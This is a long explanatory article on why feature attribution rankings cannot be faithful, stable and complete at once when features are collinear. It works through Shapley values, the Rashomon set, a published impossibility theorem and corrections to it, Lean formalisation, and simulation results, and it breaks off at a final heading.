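# Why feature attribution rankings cannot be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear

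## What is a feature attribution ranking, and what does collinearity do to it?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input of a predictive model, a "feature", contributes to the model's output. Analysts usually use these numbers to rank the features by importance. The ranking becomes unreliable when two features carry nearly the same information.

Take a data set with two features, x1 and x2, where x2 is an exact copy of x1. Perhaps two clerks entered the same measurement in two columns. Here are three models that someone might fit to it:

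- 2·x1
- x1 + x2
- 2·x2

Because x1 equals x2 in every row, the three models make identical predictions and therefore identical errors, so more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. But their attributions give three different rankings. In the first model, x1 ranks first and x2 gets zero attribution. In the second, the two features tie. In the third, x2 ranks first and x1 gets zero attribution.

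Each ranking is correct about its own model. For an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the formulas would give 2, 1 and 0, but no such input ever occurs, so the data cannot favour one formula over another. It is therefore a mistake to treat any one of the rankings as a fact about the features themselves. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no fixed ranking can agree with every such model and also order every pair of features.

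### From single cases to a ranking

A local attribution measures a feature's contribution to one prediction, such as the score of one loan applicant, and can be positive or negative. A global attribution summarises a feature's contribution over many cases.

Suppose the copied feature takes the values 1, 3 and 5 in three rows, with a mean of 3. For a linear model, a natural local attribution is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. In the third row, the model 2·x1 gives x1 an attribution of 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. The attributions in the first and second rows are −4 and 0. Such signed attributions always average to zero, so the usual global score is the mean of their absolute values, here (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. Sorting the features by this score produces the ranking.

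| Model | Prediction, third row | Local attributions, third row (x1; x2) | Mean absolute attributions (x1; x2) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 10 | 4; 0 | 2.67; 0 | x1 first |
| x1 + x2 | 10 | 2; 2 | 1.33; 1.33 | tie |
| 2·x2 | 10 | 0; 4 | 0; 2.67 | x2 first |

Caraker and colleagues use global scores, which assign one nonnegative number to each feature in each model, such as the feature's mean absolute Shapley value. Sorting features by score discards the size of the gaps, so a ranking looks the same whether its top two scores are far apart or nearly equal.

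### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it the basis of SHAP, a widely used framework and software package for local attributions. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in a set S have known values. With n features in all, and s of them in S, the attribution of feature j is

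φ_j = Σ_S  [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave j out. The difference on the right is the change in the expected prediction when feature j becomes known. The factor in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. So the Shapley value is an average: reveal the features one at a time, record what j adds at its turn, and average over every possible order.

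For a linear model with independent features the sum collapses. Write the model as b_0 + b_1·x_1 + … + b_n·x_n. If the features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, and v(S) simply puts the mean in place of each unknown value. Revealing feature j then changes a single term, from b_j × mean_j to b_j × x_j. The change is the same for every S, and the weights add up to 1, which leaves

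φ_j = b_j (x_j − mean_j).

The proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) follows these steps. Readers can also check them by hand on the model x1 + x2, in the row where both features equal 5. The expected prediction is 6 when neither feature is known, 8 when only one is known, and 10 when both are known. Feature x1 adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 2.

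That calculation treated x1 and x2 as independent, although one is a copy of the other. It filled in x2 with its mean of 3 even when x1 was known to be 5. Lundberg and Lee list independence as one of the assumptions that simplify the computation. Shapley values that assume independence are called marginal. Conditional Shapley values instead use the known features to infer the missing one.

The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is unique. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature effects, only one has three properties. The effects and a constant add up to the prediction; a missing feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall. The third property compares attributions across two models, but none of the three requires equally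 accurate models to rank the features in the same order. For example, the Shapley values of 2·x1 and 2·x2 satisfy all three properties and still give opposite rankings.

### Gradients and permutation importance

Three other scores recur in the literature.

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature at the case in question:

∂f(x) / ∂x_j.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, average that slope along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and multiply the result by the distance travelled:

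IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_j dα.

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's expected error when someone shuffles the values of one feature among the cases:

PI_j = (error with x_j shuffled) − (error with the data intact).

Integrated gradients, the second method, correct a defect of the first. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute that whole increase to the input. On a linear model they reduce to b_j(x_j − x′_j), which is the Shapley result if the baseline x′ is the mean.

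Permutation importance is a global score by definition, and it measures a feature's effect on the model's accuracy, while the other scores measure its effect on the model's output. Shuffling a feature keeps the distribution of its values but breaks their link to the outcome. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define permutation importance for any fixed prediction model and mainly use the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before, instead of the difference. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the error.

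### Two meanings of "complete"

The word "complete" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In one, used by Sundararajan and colleagues, an attribution method is complete if the attributions add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in the same way, but subtracts the average prediction over a set of baseline inputs. The property is also called "efficiency" and, in the SHAP framework, "local accuracy".

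Caraker and colleagues call a ranking complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. Below, "complete" has only this meaning, and "sum-to-output property" refers to the other notion.

The copied feature shows that attributions can have the sum-to-output property without giving a complete ranking. In the third row, the prediction is 10 and the average prediction is 6, so the two attributions must sum to 4. They are 4 and 0 for the first model, 2 and 2 for x1 + x2, and 0 and 4 for the third model. All three sets have the sum-to-output property, which fixes only their total, but the ranking from x1 + x2 is incomplete because the two features tie.

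### Collinear features

Exact copies of features are rare outside data-entry errors, but near-copies are common. The standard measure of how closely two features track each other is their correlation ρ, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and at either extreme one feature is an exact linear function of the other. Features are collinear when they correlate so strongly that one can largely be predicted from another, or from several others together.

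Size measurements are a common example of collinearity. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995), a widely used data set, includes the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei in images of tissue samples from 569 breast masses. A nucleus with a larger radius normally has a longer perimeter and a larger area too, and for a perfect circle the radius determines both.

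Abo El Nasr, Abdelmegaly and Abdo (2024), in *Performance evaluation of different regression models*, report a correlation of 0.987 between perimeter and area in these data. Their linear regression, which predicted the radius from the diagnosis and the nine other average measurements, explained 99.94% of the variance in the radius. The radius is close to redundant for a model that already has the perimeter and the area.

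Such redundancy can distort an importance score even when the model stays the same. In *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, a model reaches about 97% accuracy on the Wisconsin data, yet permutation importance rates none of its features as important. This can happen because the model's weight is spread across redundant features. If a linear model splits a total weight of 2 evenly over k copies of a feature and predicts the outcome correctly up to random noise, shuffling one copy raises the expected squared error by 8/k² times the feature's variance. With ten copies, each one scores a hundredth of what a single column would score, although the model depends just as heavily on the information they share.

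In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat radius, perimeter and area as overlapping measures of nuclear size and interpret importance mainly by groups of features, a sensible precaution for these data.

### Equally good models and the Rashomon set

Linear formulas are enough for the running example, but much of the evidence on attribution concerns three other kinds of model:

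- Gradient-boosted trees are decision trees built one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
- A random forest consists of many decision trees, each grown with some randomness in its data or in the features it may use, whose votes or average give the prediction.
- The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

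Training often involves chance, for example in choosing the rows for a tree or the starting weights of a neural network. A new random seed can therefore produce a different model from the same data, and the new model may be just as accurate.

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this abundance of good models the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. His simplest example is a search for the best regression using five of 30 variables. Of the about 140,000 possible subsets, many will generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. He writes out three hypothetical equations of this kind. The first and third share one variable, and the second shares none with either.

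Breiman also reports that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Although these experiments do not isolate collinearity as the cause, they show that models with nearly equal accuracy can use the inputs very differently. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) state in *Position* that this effect occurs in many real data sets. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates Breiman's point that an analyst who fits a model to learn how the data arose therefore cannot determine which model generated them.

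Fisher and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. Choose a class F of models, a reference model f_ref and a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error exceeds that of the reference by no more than ε:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }.

Ideally, the reference would be the best model in the class, but that model is generally unknown. Fisher and colleagues therefore allow any reference model fixed in advance. The resulting set always contains the set that the best model would have given.

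In the copied-feature example, if the reference model is 2·x1, the Rashomon set includes every model b1·x1 + b2·x2 whose coefficients add up to 2, even with ε = 0. These models include the three from the start and 5·x1 − 3·x2, in which the second feature appears to push the prediction down.

With near-copies, the models no longer agree exactly, and the tolerance has to cover the difference. Suppose one model puts all its weight on one feature, and another puts the same weight on the other feature. If the features are rescaled to the same mean and variance, the mean squared difference between the models' predictions is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the predictions, where ρ is the correlation between the features. For perimeter and area, which have a correlation of 0.987, the difference is only 2.6% of the variance, but the two models rank the features in opposite orders.

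## Why can no ranking be faithful, stable and complete at once?

When two good models order perimeter and area differently, a single ranking for both must contradict one of them or leave the pair undecided. Caraker and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about three properties people tend to expect of a ranking.

Write φ_j(f) for the global attribution of feature j in model f, and j ≻ k for "the ranking places j above k". The properties are:

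- **Faithful** to a model f: j ≻ k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- **Stable**: the relation ≻ is the same for every model.
- **Complete**: for any two different features j and k, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

The theorem also requires the models to satisfy the Rashomon property. This means that for every pair of features j and k in the same correlated group, some model f has φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and another model f′ has φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′).

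This condition does not require the models to be accurate. It matters in practice only when every model in the class is good, as in a Rashomon set, because a bad enough model can rank features in any order.

### The proof

The theorem states that if the models have the Rashomon property, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to all of them. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two features from the same group. By the Rashomon property, some model ranks them one way and another model ranks them the other way.
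2. By completeness, the ranking places one of the two features above the other. Call the higher one j and the lower one k.
3. By stability, j ≻ k holds for every model, including the model f′ that gives k the larger attribution.
4. Faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, which contradicts j ≻ k.

In the running example, a fixed ranking that puts x1 first is unfaithful to the model 2·x2, and one that puts x2 first is unfaithful to 2·x1. The model x1 + x2 is irrelevant to the argument because its scores tie, so faithfulness to it requires neither order.

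The last step is a contradiction only if j ≻ k rules out k ≻ j. The three definitions do not include this assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call antisymmetry. Without it, a relation that placed each feature above the other would satisfy all three. The computer-checked version of the proof adds antisymmetry as an assumption. A second version instead strengthens faithfulness to "j ≻ k if and only if φ_j(f) > φ_k(f)", so it does not need antisymmetry as a separate assumption.

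Given antisymmetry, the proof does not need completeness. Faithfulness to 2·x1 requires x1 ≻ x2, faithfulness to 2·x2 requires x2 ≻ x1, and no single antisymmetric relation can satisfy both. Read literally, the definitions therefore also rule out ties, since a tie does not place x1 above x2 as 2·x1 requires.

Yet Caraker and colleagues recommend ties and count them as faithful, because a tie gives no order that could conflict with a model's. This implies a weaker definition, under which a ranking is faithful if it never places j above k when the model's attributions place k above j. The theorem still holds under this definition, and it needs all three properties. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. Because the two models order the features oppositely, the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

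### What each pair of properties allows

Suppose the models in the running example also use a third feature, x3, which is independent of the others and has a mean absolute attribution of 4 in every model. Then x3 ranks first in every model, and only the order of x1 and x2 differs between models.

| Properties kept | Ranking | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and complete | x3, x1, x2 for the model 2·x1; x3, x2, x1 for the model 2·x2 | The order changes with the model |
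| Stable and complete | x3, x1, x2 for every model | The order is wrong about 2·x2 |
| Faithful (milder sense) and stable | x3 first, with x1 and x2 tied | Nothing separates x1 from x2 |

A model's own ranking is faithful and, unless two scores tie, complete. Its instability can go unnoticed for a long time, because training with the same procedure and random seed gives the same ranking on every run. A different order may appear only when someone retrains the model with a different procedure or seed, or compares it with another model.

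A ranking can easily be both stable and complete. Alphabetical order is both, and so is any order an expert wrote down before training began.

A ranking can also be faithful and stable but uninformative. If a method gives every feature the same score in every model, all the features tie and the ranking never contradicts the models' scores. A useful partial order must therefore order the features in each pair on which the models agree, as the one in the table does by placing x3 first.

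Which pair of properties to keep depends on the question. An engineer debugging a deployed model needs that model's own ranking. A researcher who wants to learn which measurements predict cancer has less use for it, because even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set" (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Hancox-Li argues that robust explanations are desirable to the extent that people want to find real patterns in the world. That argument is mainly about small changes to the input data, but the same reasoning applies to a change of model.

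Some questions allow only two answers, such as whether x2 raises or lowers the prediction in the third row of the running example. The attribution of x2 there is +4 in the model 2·x2 but −6 in the equally accurate model 5·x1 − 3·x2. Caraker and colleagues show that for such questions, faithfulness and stability conflict even when completeness is not required. The way to resolve the conflict is to allow a further answer, such as "it depends on the model".

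### Are there only two families of methods?

Caraker and colleagues go further and claim to have mapped every possible method. They describe a method by three quantities:

- Its stability S is the expected Spearman correlation between the rankings from two independent runs. Spearman correlation compares two lists of ranks and is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.
- Its unfaithfulness U is the chance that it orders two exchangeable features against a randomly drawn model. Features are exchangeable if swapping them leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcome unchanged, as with x1 and its copy x2.
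- It is either complete or allows ties.

According to the claim, there are only two families of attribution methods. Single-model methods are complete but unstable, with U = 1/2. Ensemble methods, which average attributions over many models, have U = 0 because they report exchangeable features as tied, and they become more stable as the number of models grows.

The claim is broader than the proof, which covers only methods that turn attributions into one deterministic ranking. The proof does not cover methods that report how often one feature outranks another (such as "x1 ranks above x2 in 60% of models"), a confidence interval for each feature's rank, or every order that some good model supports. The front page of the paper's code repository limits the result to deterministic methods, but then states that every attribution method falls into one of the two families.

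Alphabetical order is a counterexample even among deterministic methods, because it belongs to neither family. It is perfectly stable (S = 1) and complete, with U = 1/2, whereas single-model methods are not perfectly stable and ensemble methods are not complete. The proof excludes such orders as suboptimal, but that is a judgement about which methods are worth using and does not show that every method belongs to one of the two families.

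That judgement is also hard to defend by the paper's own three measures. Alphabetical order matches the single-model methods on unfaithfulness and completeness and beats them on stability. Its fault is that it ignores the model it is supposed to explain, but U does not capture this because it compares a method's order with a randomly drawn model.

A narrower claim still holds. If no model gives two exchangeable features equal scores, a deterministic method must either leave them tied or rank one above the other, which will be wrong for half the models on average.

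### How often can a fixed order be right?

The theorem does not establish how often models reverse the order of two features. If one model in a thousand does, no fixed order is faithful to all the models, but the majority's order is right for 99.9% of them.

Exchangeable features are the worst case. Suppose the training procedure treats two such features, j and k, alike, so that swapping their columns in the data swaps their attributions. Then a trained model is as likely to rank j above k as k above j. Each ranking has probability at most one half, and less if ties can occur, so any fixed order of the two features agrees with at most half of the models.

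Caraker and colleagues also state that a fixed order contradicts exactly half of the models, which is true only if ties never occur. Suppose training produces 2·x1 in 40% of runs, 2·x2 in 40%, and x1 + x2, a tie, in the remaining 20%. A fixed order then agrees with 40% of the models and contradicts 40%.

Ties also occur in the paper's own idealised account of gradient-boosted trees, where one feature in each correlated group dominates and the others tie. In a group of five, one feature beats another in one model out of five, loses in one and ties in three. Its probability of ranking higher is one half only if someone breaks the ties at random.

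Another of their results needs correcting. For a group of m exchangeable features whose order is uniformly random across models, any fixed order has an expected Spearman correlation of 0 with a model's order, not −1/(m − 1) as they state. Their negative value would make a fixed order worse than a random one.

With two features, half of the models have the same order as the fixed ranking (correlation +1) and half have the reverse (−1), so the average correlation is 0, whereas the formula −1/(m − 1) gives −1. With three features, the six possible orders have correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1 with the fixed one, which also average to 0. The average is 0 for any number of features m because every feature has the same average rank, (m + 1)/2, so the fixed order cannot predict which features will rank higher. The formula instead gives the correlation between the ranks of two different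 features within one random order.

The claim about two families contains a similar mistake. For single-model methods, the paper's ceiling on S is 1 − 3m²/(P³ − P), where P is the total number of features. The derivation covers two models with different dominant features, but S is an average over all pairs of models, including those with the same dominant feature. With only two features, both exchangeable, the ceiling is −1, while the true expected correlation is again 0.

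Neither correction affects the theorem or the bound of one half, but they do change what the result means in practice. For exchangeable features, a fixed order gives no information about a model's order, though it is not systematically misleading.

### How does it compare with Arrow's theorem?

Caraker and colleagues compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting. Arrow considered rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and asked for three properties. The first is that if every voter prefers a to b, so does the group. The second is that the group's order of a and b depends only on how the voters order a and b. The third is that no single voter dictates the result. Arrow proved that no rule has all three properties for every possible set of votes.

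Both theorems show that a few reasonable demands are incompatible, and the paper's repository describes them as having the same structure. The paper's appendix, which attempts to derive both from a common framework, is more careful. It concludes that the shared part is "a one-line observation" that one fixed ranking cannot agree with all models if the models disagree.

Arrow's rule can use every vote to produce a ranking, and the impossibility remains. A stable ranking, as Caraker and colleagues define it, cannot depend on the models at all, so it fails as soon as two models disagree about a single pair of features. The attribution problem needs only two features, whereas Arrow's problem does not arise with two options, because majority voting then has all the required properties.

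The attribution theorem is therefore correct, but its proof adds little to its premise, the Rashomon property, which is that models rank the features in opposite orders. The theorem is important only if this premise holds for models that people actually train, which depends on the data and training procedures.

### What does the computer-checked proof establish?

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. They report 305 theorems and lemmas. The first author developed the initial 49 over several weeks with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and AI agents wrote the rest in a single session. None of the proofs contains Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

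A theorem in Lean can still depend on axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. The core impossibility theorem uses none of the paper's own axioms and states the Rashomon property as an explicit hypothesis. The quantitative theory uses 16 axioms, although most individual results need fewer. For example, the formula for how strongly one feature dominates in boosted trees needs nine. Only the results on averaging over models and on how many models an analyst must train need all 16.

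The work in Lean exposed two contradictions in the first version of these axioms:

- One axiom stated that in every collection of trained models, the features of a group take the dominant role equally often. A collection that repeats a single model refutes it.
- Another stated that two features in the same group have equal total attributions across any collection. This conflicts with the authors' formulas for individual models whenever one feature dominates more often than the other.

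Contradictory axioms imply every statement, including false ones, so Lean would have accepted anything derived from them. The paper repairs both by making equal turns an explicit assumption of the results that need it. It then shows that the revised axioms are consistent by constructing a small example with four features in two groups, a correlation of 0.5 within each group, and 100 trees. The dominant feature in a group accounts for about 57 of the points where the trees split the data, and its partner for about 43.

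The axioms can be consistent and still be false of real boosted trees. The repository's front page, dated 25 April 2026, lists only six axioms, because the other ten are now definitions or derived results. For instance, the formula for the number of splits used to be an assumption and is now a definition. That tidies the logic, but only measurements on trained models can show whether the formula is accurate.

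Lean also does not check whether a formal statement captures its intended meaning. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes an audit of 20 formalised items of textbook mathematics. The auditors confirmed eight mismatches that Lean would not have detected, such as added hypotheses, restricted parameters and statements covered only in part. Lean will also accept a theorem with an assumption that its proof never needs. Completeness is such an assumption under the literal definition of faithfulness.

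## When do equally good models rank features in opposite orders?

The impossibility theorem applies only where equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that if two features are exchangeable, then for any model that scores them unequally, there is an equally accurate model that ranks them the other way round.

### The swap argument

Suppose features j and k are exchangeable and a model f has φ_j(f) > φ_k(f). Swapping inputs j and k in f gives its twin, f′. For example, the twin of 3·x1 + x2 is x1 + 3·x2.

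1. The twin's output for any row equals f's output for the same row with the two values exchanged.
2. Because the features are exchangeable, the exchanged rows are exactly as common as the original ones, so f and f′ have the same expected error.
3. The twin uses k exactly as f uses j. Therefore φ_k(f′) = φ_j(f) and φ_j(f′) = φ_k(f), and the order reverses.

The model class must contain the twin of f, which is f with the two features swapped. Linear models, decision trees, random forests and neural networks normally meet this condition because they don't give any column a fixed role. The attribution method must also treat all columns alike, and f must give the two features different scores. Swapping the features in x1 + x2 leaves the model unchanged, so it yields no reversal.

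Showing that training can produce the twin, and not only that the twin exists, requires the assumption behind the bound of one half, which is that the training procedure treats the two columns alike. Both orders then occur as long as there is some chance of unequal scores. Caraker and colleagues try to show the stronger claim that ties have probability zero, but they call that argument informal, and it conflicts with their own idealised account of boosted trees.

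These probabilities are taken over both new training data and new random seeds. In any one sample, one of the two features will by chance correlate slightly better with the outcome, and a training procedure that is sensitive to this difference may rank the same feature first with every seed. Symmetry therefore does not support the paper's stronger claim that retraining on the same data with a new seed reverses the order half the time.

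Exactly exchangeable features are rare in practice, but near-substitutes occur. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) examines a large set of near-optimal sparse logistic models and reports that feature 599 appears in place of feature 600 with a similar importance score. The paper interprets the two as nearly interchangeable correlated predictors.

### What does a reversal cost in a linear model?

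When two features have different effects, reversing their order costs some accuracy. In linear regression the cost has an exact formula.

Let x_j and x_k be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, where ρ is at least 0. Suppose the outcome is

y = β_j x_j + β_k x_k + noise,

where the noise is independent of the features and β_j > β_k > 0. Write d for the difference β_j − β_k. Because the two features have the same distribution, their mean absolute marginal Shapley values are proportional to the absolute values of the coefficients. The larger coefficient ranks first.

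Now take a model with other coefficients, b_j and b_k, and let u = b_j − β_j and v = b_k − β_k. Its mean squared error exceeds the lowest possible one by the variance of u·x_j + v·x_k:

excess error = u² + v² + 2ρuv.

It helps to split the change into a part s that moves both coefficients together and a part t that transfers weight from one feature to the other. With u = s + t and v = s − t, the formula becomes

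excess error = 2(1 + ρ)s² + 2(1 − ρ)t².

Feature j loses its lead when t = −d/2, and s can stay at zero. The cost is then

d²(1 − ρ)/2.

The two features tie at exactly this increase in loss, and any further transfer reverses their order. A model could also reverse the order by making one coefficient negative, but that increases the loss more when the effects are positive and ρ ≥ 0.

The table below shows how much the mean squared error rises when a model reverses the ranking of features with effects 1.1 and 0.9 (d = 0.2). The third column compares this rise with the variance of β_j x_j + β_k x_k, the part of the outcome that the features explain. The last column gives the largest difference d for which a model can reverse the ranking if its mean squared error may rise by 0.002.

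| ρ | Extra error for d = 0.2 | Share of explained variance | Largest d overturned for 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.99% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.053% | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.005% | 0.63 |

When two features have a correlation of 0.99, reversing their ranking lowers accuracy only a hundredth as much as it would if they were independent. Few analysts would notice so small a drop on test data.

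The same quantities appear in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as a model's parameters move away from their true values. Its entries are the expected second derivatives of the log-likelihood, with the sign reversed. For the linear model with normal noise of variance σ², each observation contributes

(1/σ²) × [ 1, ρ ; ρ, 1 ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The matrix has two eigenvalues, each giving the curvature of the log-likelihood in one direction. The eigenvalue for moving both coefficients together is (1 + ρ)/σ². For transferring weight between them, it is (1 − ρ)/σ², which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. The likelihood is then almost flat in the direction that decides the ranking.

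The matrix also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the difference between the coefficients. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate from n observations has a variance of at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)).

Caraker and colleagues extend the argument to other models with a smooth loss. Suppose the best model gives j and k equal positive parameters, and a larger parameter means a larger attribution. Shifting a little weight from one parameter to the other, in either direction, then produces two near-optimal models that rank j and k in opposite orders. They offer a similar argument for very wide neural networks, but only as a conjecture.

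When many features are correlated, their correlation matrix can have many small eigenvalues. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these small eigenvalues make the fitted weights vary more from one data set to another. One example is a model that predicts the critical temperature of 21,263 superconducting materials from 81 features, most of them overlapping summaries of eight elemental properties. Physically similar features can receive large weights of opposite sign, even when the model predicts new data well. The paper concludes that such weights need not reflect meaningful contributions.

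### Can uncorrelated features trade places?

The swap argument doesn't depend on correlation, so it also applies at ρ = 0, which Caraker and colleagues list as one of only three ways to escape the theorem. Let x1 and x2 be independent, with the same distribution and a true effect of 1 each. The models 1.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 and 0.9·x1 + 1.1·x2 are equally accurate, each with an excess error of only 0.02, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The Fisher information argument also works at ρ = 0, since it requires the eigenvalue to be positive but not necessarily small.

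In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated 50 features in ten groups of five, with equal effects within each group, and repeated the experiment 50 times with fresh data. For a tuned boosted-tree model, the standard deviation of the scores within a group averaged 16% of the group's mean score at ρ = 0 and 23% at ρ = 0.9. The features in a group are exchangeable by design, so which one scores highest is random, even when they are independent.

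The Spearman correlation between the full rankings was 0.972 at ρ = 0 and 0.958 at ρ = 0.9. Correlations this high can occur even when features are randomly ordered within each group. If the order of the ten groups never changed and the features within each were ordered at random, the expected correlation would be 0.990.

Collinearity also lets features with *unequal* effects swap ranks with little loss in predictive performance. In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues varied the correlation and the effect difference. The table gives some of their disagreement rates, which are the chances that two independently trained models order the pair differently.

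| ρ | Equal effects | Difference 0.2 | Difference 0.5 | Difference 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

With equal effects, the correlation makes no difference. With unequal effects, it decides how large a gap the models can overturn.

The exact thresholds are uncertain. In a second simulation in the same paper, with 20 boosted-tree models per setting, the disagreement rate was zero at ρ = 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, compared with 48% in the table. Caraker and colleagues infer from this simulation that the change from unstable to stable is abrupt, but in the first simulation the rate at ρ = 0.9 falls gradually and reaches zero only at a difference of 1.0.

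### Does more data settle the order?

In linear regression with ρ below 1, the excess error is zero only when u and v are both zero, so there is exactly one best model. If the features are exchangeable, swapping that model's two coefficients must also give a best model, so the coefficients are equal and perfect estimates produce a tie. Caraker and colleagues are therefore wrong about this case when they state that the ranking of symmetric features is a coin flip "even with infinite data and perfect estimates".

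When two features have equal true coefficients, their estimates differ by chance in a finite sample, so either feature may rank first. Both orders are equally likely at every sample size, but the difference between the estimates shrinks as the sample grows. With ρ = 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 2,000 observations and 0.01 with 200,000.

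More data does settle the order when the true effects are unequal. If they differ by 0.2 and the other settings stay the same, least squares ranks the wrong feature first in about 26% of samples of 200 observations, about 2% of samples of 2,000, and practically no samples of 20,000. At ρ = 0.99, the same reliability requires ten times as many observations.

The claim about infinite data does hold for model classes that have more than one best model. For example, if a model can make only one yes-or-no split on one feature, and x1 and x2 are exchangeable, the best splits on x1 and x2 are equally accurate however much data there is. Linear models also have many best solutions when features are exact copies of each other.

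*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, traces the ambiguity to two sources. Reducing the world to a data-generating process creates ambiguity that no sample can remove. Approximating that process with finite data creates more, which better data and algorithms can reduce. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on the second source in *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that explanations within a Rashomon set tend to become more stable as the training data grow.

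### Which conditions prevent reversals?

If training is deterministic, the same data always give the same ranking. Caraker and colleagues confirmed this with XGBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees. Without random sampling of rows or columns, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings.

Fixing the seed does not prevent disagreement when the training data change. The same authors fixed the seed and trained 50 models on different random subsets of the Wisconsin breast cancer data, each containing 80% of the rows. The disagreement rate exceeded 10% for 45 of the 435 feature pairs, compared with 67 pairs when they kept the data fixed and let XGBoost sample rows at random. In their simulated data with ρ = 0.9, Caraker and colleagues traced 41% of the variance in a single model's scores to the training seed and 38% to the data sample, so fixing the seed would leave much of the variation in place.

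Apicella and colleagues trained 100 neural networks per setting, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They compared attributions between near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and found that the networks often relied on different features. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap among the top-ranked features. On images, the overlap differed less between the sources of randomness. Like Breiman's experiments, this one does not isolate the effect of collinearity.

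A tree algorithm that always breaks ties by choosing the leftmost column will consistently favour the same one of two identical features. The ranking is then stable, but it depends on column order. A deliberate preference is easier to defend. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that a large Rashomon set may contain models that rely more on features people trust. Choosing such a model can fix the order, but the order then depends on the analyst's judgement because the data didn't settle it.

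Sharma and colleagues find that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, suppresses the unstable directions, though they still advise caution in interpreting the weights. With only two standardised features, ridge always ranks them in the same order as ordinary least squares. Let r be their correlation in the sample and α the strength of the penalty. Ridge multiplies the sum of the least-squares coefficients by (1 + r)/(1 + r + α) and their difference by (1 − r)/(1 − r + α). Both factors are positive, so the sum and difference keep their signs, and the same feature keeps the larger absolute coefficient. The weights therefore vary less from sample to sample, but their order reverses just as often.

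Rankings of collinear features can still be stable when one feature is **clearly more important** than the other. This is the most useful exception because it does not depend on freezing the pipeline or favouring a column. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the predictions, and Caraker and colleagues found no instability in the order of the two. The difference in importance needed for a stable order depends on the correlation, the noise and the amount of data, so a high correlation alone does not show that a ranking is unreliable.

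### What if only one model matters?

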